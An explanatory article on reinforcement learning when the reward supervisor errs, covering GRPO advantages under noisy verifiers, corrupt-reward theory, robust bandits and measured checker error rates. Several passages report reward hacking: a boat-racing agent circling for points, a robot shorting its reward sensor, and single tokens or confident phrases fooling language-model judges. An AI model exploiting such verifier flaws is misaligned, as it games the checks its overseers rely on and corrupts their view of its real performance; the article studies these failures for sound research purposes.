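# Reinforcement learning with a fallible supervisor: how agents cope with wrong and noisy reward signals

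## Learning from the environment and from a supervisor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number that grades the result, the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought higher rewards. In supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct answer, but a reinforcement learner never sees the correct action. Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent gets only a reward after acting, and that this reward may be late, noisy or incomplete.

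Sometimes the environment supplies the reward, as a game does when it ends in a win or a loss. Often the reward comes from a supervisor, meaning anything else that scores the agent during training. A supervisor can be a person watching the agent, a rule written by a programmer, a model of human judgements, or a program that checks answers. When a supervisor makes a mistake, its score differs from the true reward, which is the score the designer intends, but the agent learns only from the supervisor's score. Some of these mistakes only slow the agent's learning, while others teach it the wrong behaviour.

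### A robot in a corridor

A robot moves along a corridor of five cells. The leftmost cell is a stairwell, and entering it ends the attempt with no reward. The rightmost is the goal, which gives a reward of 1. In the three cells between, the robot can step left or right, and only a step into the goal earns a reward. The state is the cell the robot is in, and the action is the step it takes. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action or, more generally, into a probability for each action. For example, a poor policy would be to choose left or right by tossing a fair coin in every cell.

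The agent's aim is the total reward over the whole attempt, and the best next step may pay nothing at all. Bista's example is a drone that has to leave an area of high demand in order to recharge. The usual measure of the total is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second and so on, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a grid of just this shape to show what γ does. At γ = 0 only the final step into the goal has any value, and a robot in the middle cell has no reason to prefer right to left. At γ = 1 it has no reason either, because it can wander left, turn round and still collect its 1. At γ = 0.9 stepping right from the middle is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729, so the shortest path wins.

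Much of the later argument uses the term advantage, which is defined in terms of value. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking that action, minus the value of the state. Without discounting, the three middle cells in the coin-tossing robot example have values of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, which are the robot's chances of reaching the goal from each. In the centre, a step right therefore has an advantage of +1/4 and a step left has an advantage of −1/4. The advantages in a state always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy picks each action, because an advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the agent usually does in that state.

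### Why designers use supervisors

A five-cell corridor is easy, but in a corridor of 101 cells, a coin-tossing robot that starts next to the stairwell reaches the goal only once in a hundred attempts on average. The other attempts all return zero, whether the robot nearly reached the goal or fell down the stairs at once. Murphy calls this problem sparse reward. The reward function can be correct and still give the agent almost nothing to learn from.

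Help from outside is the obvious answer. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, separate what an agent learns from its own dealings with the environment from what it learns from an outside source. Their illustration is someone who eats berries and falls ill, and so learns that the berries are poisonous. A friend's warning beforehand would have carried the same information from outside, at less cost. (The friend might also have been wrong about the berries.)

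In other cases there is no task reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two replies to a user panicking about a presentation the next day, one brisk and one warm. Most people could say which they prefer, but no environment gives a reward for the better one, and nobody knows how to write the preference as a formula.

The oldest kind of supervisor is the hand-written heuristic. Bignold and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal point. The environment rewarded the agent only on arrival, so the experimenters added a smaller-scale signal called a shaping reward, given along the way for cycling towards the goal, and the agent learned faster. A human trainer can also give extra rewards without writing a rule, for instance by watching the robot in the corridor and pressing a button after each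 good step.

Training runs take many more scores than a person can give by hand, which is one reason to train a reward model on a limited stock of human judgements and let it score the rest. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model that became the pattern for later ones, is the standard case. By Lambert's account, people ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The developers fitted a reward model to the resulting pairs and then trained the language model against it on about 31,000 prompts. The usual fitting rule sets the probability that a person prefers answer c to answer d at

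P(c preferred to d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_d))

where r_c and r_d are the two scores. A gap of 2 points means an 88% chance of preference. Only the gap enters the formula, so a score has no meaning by itself, and the model has learned what people picked, which is not always what was good.

A process reward model gives a score at the end of each reasoning step, rather than one score for the finished solution. The score is typically +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one. Lambert cautions that these labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it leads anywhere useful.

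When answers are definitely right or wrong, a verifier can replace the learned model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a Chinese reasoning model that made this approach popular, describes how this works in its mathematics evaluations. A program reads the final answer from a marked box, rounds numbers where necessary, parses expressions with an algebra package and compares the result with the answer key. For code, developers can run the program against a set of tests. When neither a key nor a test will do, they may use a second language model as a judge. In one widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the judge receives two answers to a question and returns a verdict of A, B or tie. The prompt includes instructions to ignore the answers' length and order, which suggests that these can otherwise influence the verdict.

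### On top of the task reward, or instead of it

A designer can connect any of these supervisors to the agent in two ways, and the choice largely determines how the supervisor's mistakes can be handled.

In the first arrangement, the agent trains on r + λF, where r is the environment's task reward, F is the supervisor's score, and λ is the weight on that score. The bicycle experiment used this arrangement.

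If the programmer mixed up left and right in the five-cell corridor, the rule would award F = 1 for every step away from the goal. With γ still at 0.9 and λ at 0.1, a robot in the middle cell could then collect reward by pacing indefinitely, stepping left for 0.1 and back for nothing. The discounted total is 0.1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.53. Walking to the goal is worth 0.9, so a robot that maximises the sum still goes there. At λ = 0.2, pacing is worth 1.05, so the robot paces instead. Murphy gives the similar example of a soccer agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it, back off and touch it again instead of trying to win.

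Even the pacing robot, however, has evidence against its supervisor. Its task reward has been zero since it began pacing, whereas when it tossed a coin from the middle cell, it reached the goal half the time. An agent that records the task reward and the supervisor's reward separately, instead of adding them up, can detect from its own results that following the rule has kept it from the goal. This comparison requires some successes, though, and in the 101-cell corridor there may be none for a long while, so the agent has the least evidence in the tasks where designers most want a supervisor.

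In the second arrangement, the supervisor's score is the whole reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert explains, the designer replaces the environment's reward function with a learned model of human preferences. There is usually one prompt, one answer and one score for the whole answer, with no later states and no discounting. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the same structure, but a verifier supplies the score instead of a preference model.

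RLVR is better classed as learning from a supervisor than from the environment, because the verifier that supplies the reward is a program that can make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, observe that researchers often treat the verifier's verdict as exact. But a verifier that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", even though the two are equal. The agent then receives only the rejection, with no second signal to show that the rejection is wrong.

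An agent with several supervisors still learns from their scores rather than directly from the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how DeepSeek-R1's developers used only rule-based rewards for the reasoning stages, avoiding neural reward models because the agent might learn to game them. In a last phase, they added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, so the model trained on both kinds of score. A disagreement between two supervisors is a useful warning, but finding out which was right requires evidence from outside the training loop.

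### From a score to a change in behaviour

How much damage a wrong score does depends on what the training method makes of it. Most of the methods for language models belong to the policy-gradient family, and Lambert boils their update down to a product of two factors:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the agent's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and Δθ for the change to them. The first factor, Ψ, is a single number for how good action a turned out to be. The second factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely in state s. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and a larger Ψ in either direction produces a larger change. The formula has no term for how much the score is trusted, so a mistaken +1 moves the weights as far as a deserved one.

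In practice Ψ is usually an advantage. For a language model the state is the question, the action is the answer, and the difficulty is to know what the model would have scored on average. An earlier method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second large network to estimate this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which needs no such network and so saves memory. The model answers the same question several times, the supervisor scores every answer, and the group supplies its own average. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, gives the formula for answer i:

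advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of the answer, meaning every word or piece of a word, receives this same advantage.

Suppose a model samples four answers to a question whose correct answer is one half. A and B are both right, but A ends in "1/2" and B ends in "0.5". C and D are wrong. If the verifier makes no mistake, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If it rejects B because of the notation, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. In the last column, the verifier makes the opposite mistake and accepts C.

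| Answer | No mistake (1, 1, 0, 0) | Verifier rejects B (1, 0, 0, 0) | Verifier accepts C (1, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right, "1/2" | +1.00 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| B, right, "0.5" | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| C, wrong | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| D, wrong | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

One flipped verdict changes all four advantages. When the verifier rejects B, the update makes every token of B less likely, including its correct reasoning. A's advantage rises, so the model moves towards writing fractions with a slash. The wrong answers, C and D, get little more than half the penalty they should. When the verifier wrongly accepts C instead, the advantages of the two right answers shrink by over 40%, and D's penalty nearly doubles, although D is no more wrong than C.

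*OR Else* (2026), a paper on a rival form of the update, notes that the estimate depends on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root changes the ±1.00 in the first column to ±0.87, and the 1.73 and 0.58 in the others to 1.50 and 0.50. The signs and the ranking stay the same.

If a question is so hard that all four answers are wrong, a correct verifier gives each a reward of zero. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing zero by zero), and the model learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi report that such groups are common even with a correct verifier, and that one variant of GRPO filters them out. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the four wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each,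 so the mistake is the only thing the model learns from that question. Conversely, if all four answers to an easy question are right and the verifier rejects one, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −1.73.

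## The kinds of mistake a supervisor makes

In the GRPO example, one wrong verdict changed the advantage of every answer in the group. Over a whole training run, thousands of wrong verdicts may largely cancel out, or they may all push the agent in the same direction. The error rate alone does not show which will happen, so researchers also classify mistakes by what triggers them and whether they recur.

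### Direction, cause and recurrence

A false positive rewards wrong behaviour, and a false negative refuses to reward right behaviour. Each has a rate:

false positive rate = P(rewarded | truly wrong)
false negative rate = P(not rewarded | truly right)

Youden's index, J, is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. It is 1 for a perfect supervisor, 0 for one that rewards answers at random, and negative for one that is more likely to reward a wrong answer than a right one.

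Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers examined for *TinyV* (2025), a study of answer checkers, were correct. This is easy to confuse with the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, and the two figures can differ widely. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, a checker might reject 60 of those answers along with the 100 wrong ones. In that case 37.5% of its rejections are mistakes, but its false negative rate is under 7%.

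Whether a reward is a false positive also depends on what the designer wanted. If a model makes two errors that cancel out and reaches the correct number, a verifier that checks only the final answer gives it a reward of 1. That reward is right if the designer wanted correct answers, but it is a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning.

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer was right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the question or the answer. Gupta and Joshi take this distinction from a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues. A checker that rejects one right answer in ten at random has a false negative rate of 10%. So does a checker that rejects every decimal, if the model writes a tenth of its right answers as decimals, but the model can learn to avoid only the second checker's errors. Errors whose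 probability depends on the question's difficulty are also systematic, though they might look random on any single hard problem. Zhou and colleagues found a verifier that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

Mistakes can also vary from one encounter to the next or persist. If a sensor at the end of the robot's corridor misses the goal one time in five, the average reading there settles at 0.8, still far above the other cells. If the sensor is dead, every visit reads 0. A misprinted answer key is persistent even when the misprints fall on random questions, because the agent meets the same wrong key each time a question returns. A language-model judge that samples its verdicts combines both kinds of error. It might accept a certain wrong answer seven times in ten, so its verdict varies, but the average over many verdicts approaches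 0.7 when it should be 0.

A supervisor with a wrong answer key can still give correct rewards. Zuo and colleagues trained a model using its own most common answer to each question as the key. At the start, only 37% of the keys were correct but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong key and so is still marked wrong.

Mistakes may also be independent or shared across a group of answers to the same question. If a shared mistake reverses all four verdicts in the earlier example, the rewards go from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 1, 1, and both right answers get an advantage of −1. If it gives all four answers the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to one question. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), those eight verdicts can be used to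 estimate the checker's overall error rate about as well as 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may come from difficulty. If the checker makes more errors on hard questions, its failures cluster by question even when its errors on any given question are independent.

Finally, a systematic false positive is exploitable if the agent can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. This depends on the agent as well as the supervisor, since a model that never writes the phrase that fools a judge gains nothing from the flaw. Xin's audit of mathematics verifiers found a borderline case, a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the answer key is 10,000 or more. The flaw is systematic, but it is hard to exploit because the agent does not choose the questions and must still get within one of the right number. Exploitable errors can make training collapse,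 while random errors mostly slow it down.

### A reward that is wrong in the same place every time

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a formal model of persistent, systematic mistakes. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task like the robot's corridor: its states, actions and rewards (here between 0 and 1), together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the one the agent observes:

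R_obs(s) = C_s(R_true(s))

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" includes the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C, which maps the true reward to the reward the robot observes, turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing in the other rooms.

Many reinforcement learning methods tolerate noisy rewards as long as the noise averages out, so that the observed reward is an unbiased estimate of the true one. A corrupt reward can be biased. Everitt and colleagues cite an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. Its observed reward was high on every lap, so more laps would have given a more precise estimate of the same wrong value.

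They measure failure by regret, the expected true reward that an agent forgoes compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true rewards. An agent that does not know which process it is in faces a whole class M of them, and its worst-case regret is the largest it could suffer in any member. For rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and a class that contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, they prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For any policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

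Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max over π′ of Reg(M, π′, s₀, t)

In the worst case, then, the cleverest agent loses at least half as much as the most foolish one.

The robot in the shower shows why. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one possible world both readings are correct, and in another the true rewards are reversed and the corruption function swaps them. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower, it earns 70 in the first world and 30 in the second. The two totals add up to 100 however it divides its time, while a robot that knew the truth would earn 100 in either world. Its regrets in the two worlds therefore also add up to 100, and the larger is at least 50. Dividing its time equally gives a regret of 50 in both worlds, half the 100 it would risk by staying in one room,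 which is exactly the factor of two in the theorem. The general proof pairs every process with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r.

If a class of processes allows every corruption, observed reward has no connection to true reward, so Everitt and colleagues add assumptions. They assume that at most q of the risky states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are plentiful. Even under these assumptions, they prove that for any q of at least 2 there are classes of processes in which an agent's average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

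With 100 risky states, the worst-case loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1, and two corrupt states are enough to cause it. After exploring, the agent settles in whichever state looks best. The class also contains a process with identical readings in which that state's true reward is 0.01 and the worst-looking state's true reward is 1. An agent that maximises observed reward can suffer this loss, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, because neither agent can tell the two processes apart from what it observes. The result concerns the worst member of the class and doesn't estimate how often such a process arises in practice. Two remedies studied in the paper are to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states and to make it choose partly at random among states that look good.

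### A limited number of mistakes

Another line of theory limits how much the observed rewards can differ from the genuine ones over the whole run, and lets an adversary, an imagined opponent of the agent, decide where to spend that allowance. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the model for bandit problems. A bandit problem has a single state, in which the agent chooses T times among K actions, known as arms, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. The corruption budget C adds up, over all rounds, the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward:

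C = Σ_t max_a |observed reward_t(a) − genuine reward_t(a)|

Their main example is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly triggers a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular.

Standard algorithms are fragile here. One tries all the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average falls clearly behind. It decides after a number of trials that grows only with the logarithm of T, so an adversary who corrupts those early rounds can get the best arm dropped, and the agent loses reward for the rest of the run. Lykouris and colleagues ran several copies of the algorithm in parallel, so that slower, more tolerant copies could correct the faster ones. The algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) never drops an arm for good. It works in ever longer phases, keeps giving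 poor-looking arms a few trials, and bases each phase's estimates on the previous phase alone, which limits the damage from any corruption.

Their change made corruption add to the regret bound instead of multiplying it. With two arms, a million rounds and a corruption budget of 100, the 2018 worst-case bound is about 283,000 and the 2019 bound is about 1,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

No algorithm can completely avoid losing reward when feedback is corrupted. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) give the simplest argument in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. The adversary sets every observed reward to zero for the first C rounds, so the agent can only guess. If one of two arms has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, the agent loses C/2 on average over those rounds, even if it knows C in advance.

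An adversary can also do more damage with the same budget if it sees the agent's choice before altering the reward. In the 2018 model, the adversary commits to its changes before the agent picks an arm. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), it sees the choice first, so it can save its budget for the rounds in which the agent picks the best arm. Those rounds become rare once the arm looks bad. If the agent does not know C and its algorithm has the usual near-optimal guarantee for unaltered rewards, a budget of order √T can make the agent lose a constant amount per round indefinitely. In a million rounds, that is on the order of a thousand altered rewards. An adversary that has to commit first needs a budget proportional to T for the same effect.

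*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extended the model to tasks with many states, where the adversary can corrupt both the rewards and the transitions in C of the episodes. Its bound is useful only while C stays below about √T. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) removed that limit by running several algorithms, each tuned to a different guess at C, and balancing them by their regret. The newest result is for linear bandits, in which d numbers describe each action and the reward is a weighted sum of them. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) allows the adversary to see the action before corrupting the reward. To keep their estimates unbiased, many algorithms multiply the reward of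 an action they sample 1% of the time by 100, so an adversary who waits for those rounds has its corruption multiplied by 100 too. Di and Gu's estimator avoids these weights, and their bound matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but they have no efficient algorithm for general sets of actions.

| Result | Setting | Does the agent know C? | Worst-case regret, without constants and logarithms |
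|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, 2018 | Bandit, adversary commits first | No | K^1.5 · C√T |
| Gupta and colleagues | Bandit, adversary commits first | No | √(KT) + KC |
| Wang and colleagues | Bandit, adversary sees the choice | Yes | √(KT) + KC |
| Wang and colleagues | Bandit, adversary sees the choice | No | √(KT) + KC² |
| Lykouris and colleagues, 2019 | Many states | No | (1 + C)√T + C² |
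| Wei and colleagues | Many states | No | √T + C |
| Di and Gu | Linear bandit, adversary sees the choice | Yes | d√T + dC |

These guarantees suit a supervisor who makes occasional mistakes. They are too pessimistic about random error. If a verifier flips a tenth of its verdicts at random, C is at least T/10, and a bound of √T + C allows the agent to keep losing a tenth of the reward indefinitely. They also offer little against persistent error. The shower's reward is corrupt in every round, and the 2018 definition counts the largest change to any arm, whether or not the agent chose it, so C reaches T and the bound no longer limits the agent's losses. Bogunovic and colleagues count only changes to the actions the agent takes, which gives a better guarantee if the robot stays out of the shower.

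### How often real supervisors err

The theory leaves open what mistakes actual supervisors make. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it.

Programs that check answers against a key err mostly by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested several on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers on average. That share fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics collection, and below 60% on general science. *TinyV* attributes these wrong rejections mainly to differences in language, formatting and notation, especially where the key or the answer contains ordinary words.

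Checkers' tendency to reject correct answers depends largely on how they are configured. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin gave four configurations of widely used checkers the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%. Some checkers instead accept answers they should reject, chiefly those that test a stand-in for the real goal. Helff and colleagues studied a logic benchmark in which the model should find a general rule but the checker tests only the predicted labels, so a model that lists the labels passes.

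Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. When researchers expanded the tests of the HumanEval programming benchmark 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%. Rajan audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, using an attacker that searched repeatedly for a wrong repair that would pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, though an ordinary model might seldom produce such a repair. Rajan also found the opposite error in tests that a language model had written to catch these wrong repairs, 61.9% of which were defective and rejected the reference solution.

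Even a proof checker such as Lean checks only part of the work. It guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or a model has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong.

Model-based verifiers are biased towards accepting answers. Cai and colleagues tested a rule-based checker and a language model on the same benchmark, MATH-500, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison in the survey. J was 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. The table also gives figures from El Mansouri and colleagues for a reward model and from Mahmoud and colleagues for a weak judge that marks answers against lists of criteria.

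| Supervisor | Material | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak judge with criteria | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge with criteria | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The reward model is the clear exception, since it rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects nearly two in five right ones. The artificial wrong answers may have made its measured false positive rate too low if they were easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

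Judges can do far worse on particular inputs than these averages suggest. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses that contained no answer, only a single symbol or a stock opening for a line of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These models date from 2024, but the survey found that larger models were not dependably better protected. Adding more judges also helps less than one would hope. Kohli calculated that a panel of nine leading judges amounted to about two independent votes, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

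Finally, the answer key may be wrong, and a better checker would not fix that. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, a dataset used to train process reward models.

### Why the rates drift during training

Nearly all of these figures come from a fixed collection of answers, but an agent's answers change during training. An error rate is an average over the answers being judged, so it can change even if the supervisor doesn't. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of wrong answers that open with a certain confident phrase. If 1% of wrong answers open with the phrase, the false positive rate is 5.9%. Training rewards the phrase, and once half the wrong answers open with it, the rate is 47.5%.

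More capable agents can also be harder to judge correctly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that rule-based checkers accepted an average of 92% of right answers from strong reasoning models, a smaller share than from weaker ones. The paper's explanation is that only strong models solve the complicated questions, whose answers the rules tend to misjudge. Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier working without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, whose mistakes are presumably more convincing.

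Even if a supervisor's error rates stay constant, the share of its rewards that are undeserved falls as the agent improves. With the language-model verifier from the table, about 78% of accepted answers are wrong when the agent gets 10% of its questions right, and about 4% are wrong when it gets 90% right.

Fewer measurements have been made during training, and their results are mixed. In one run that used the model's majority answer as the key, the share of rewards that were correct dropped from roughly 80% to 48% over some 260 steps, even though the measured reward went on rising. By contrast, when Zhang trained a model against programming tests that let some wrong solutions pass, the amount of false positive reward did not grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key. They recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's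 own answers at the start and end of training.

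## Random mistakes and how much of them learning tolerates

An agent can still learn from a verifier that flips some of its verdicts at random, though more slowly, if the verifier favours right answers on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for how fast GRPO learns from a noisy verifier. In that equation, whether the model gets better or worse depends only on Youden's index, J.

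### From error rates to learning speed

Take a single question, and let p be the share of the model's answers to it that are wrong. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. With FP and FN for the false positive and false negative rates, a right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The average over all answers is

q = (1 − p)(1 − FN) + p · FP = (1 − FN) − J · p

Since every reward is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantages under GRPO are therefore

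right answer: (1 − FN − q) / σ = Jp / σ
wrong answer: (FP − q) / σ = −J(1 − p) / σ

The gap between them is J/σ.

Suppose half the model's answers are wrong. With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and σ is 0.5, so the gap is 2.0. Right answers get +1 and wrong ones get −1, as in the earlier example with four answers. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, q is 0.45 and σ is just under 0.5, so the gap falls to about 1.41. Many individual verdicts are wrong, but the average push towards right answers is still about 70% as strong.

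The remaining step is to find how far this push moves p. Rad and colleagues describe the model's tendency to answer wrongly by its log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)). In a policy-gradient update, a wrong answer moves z by its advantage times (1 − p), and a right answer moves it by its advantage times −p. Wrong answers make up a share p of the sample and right answers the rest, so the average movement of z is −p(1 − p) · J/σ. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With η for the learning rate, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

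dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is positive, the share shrinks towards zero, and if J is negative, it grows towards one. If J is zero, the average change is zero and the model drifts only by chance.

A verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of right ones has a negative J, 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1. When half the answers are wrong, the gap is about −0.2, so wrong answers get a higher advantage on average and more training makes the model worse.

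If the model never gives a right answer, p stays at 1, however good the verifier is. When a question has several right solutions, J still sets the direction in the extended equation, but the right solution that was most common at the start gradually displaces the others, even with a perfect verifier.

### Which kind of error costs more

Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as with a perfect verifier. This rule leaves out σ, which also depends on the verifier's errors. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as the model approaches perfection, and dividing by a small σ magnifies the few differences in reward that remain. A verifier that keeps rejecting correct answers keeps σ large, so those differences are magnified less. Solving the equation for three verifiers with the same J gives very different training times, shown here as multiples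 of the time needed with a perfect verifier.

| Verifier | J | From half wrong to 10% wrong | From half wrong to 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% false positives only | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 30% false negatives only | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

When most answers are wrong, the ranking reverses, because σ stays the same if one swaps the two error rates and also swaps the shares of right and wrong answers. The verifier with 30% false positives therefore needs 3.7 times as long to bring a model from 1% right to half right. So false positives slow learning more than false negatives do on questions the model usually fails, but less on questions it usually gets right.

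### Experiments with injected errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 problems, with eight answers per problem. They used a test suite to get the true verdict on each answer, then flipped verdicts independently at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured first-attempt accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

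| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The gains are close to proportional to J, and the model barely changed at J = 0. The collapse at J = −0.1 is larger than expected for such a small value. Rad and colleagues suspect that the limit on answer length contributes to it. A failing model may write longer answers, and the training software gives zero to any answer it cuts off. These extra rejections would push J down further.

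At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the speed of convergence late in training, but that part of their theory predicts better results from the verifier with only false positives, which did worse. The early stage explains the result better. When 87% of answers are wrong, the advantage gap between right and wrong answers is about 1.56 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives.

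These runs support the claim about direction, but they cannot confirm that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy, because the noisy runs were still improving when they stopped.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, went further and randomly flipped up to 40% of rewards in mathematics training, which leaves J as low as 0.2. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report that accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 67 points, about 3 points less than without noise. They dispute the finding's relevance, arguing that deployed verifiers are mostly fixed rules, which make the same mistake every time they see the same answer.

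Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026, revised September 2026) report the most careful measurements of random error in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with sixteen answers to each and a reward equal to the share of three unit tests passed. In the main experiment, each group of answers had a fixed probability of having all its test results inverted. They averaged two fixed evaluations late in training to avoid choosing a moment when the score happened to be high. Runs without noise scored 0.890. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, 25% by 1.4 points and 30% by 2.0.

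The confidence intervals are wider than those losses. At 20% noise the interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and at 5% noise, with only three runs, from 4.3 worse to 2.7 better. The loss from 20% noise is therefore probably under three points in this setting, but the experiment can't rule out a loss. All the evaluations also used the same 90 problems, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing those problems.

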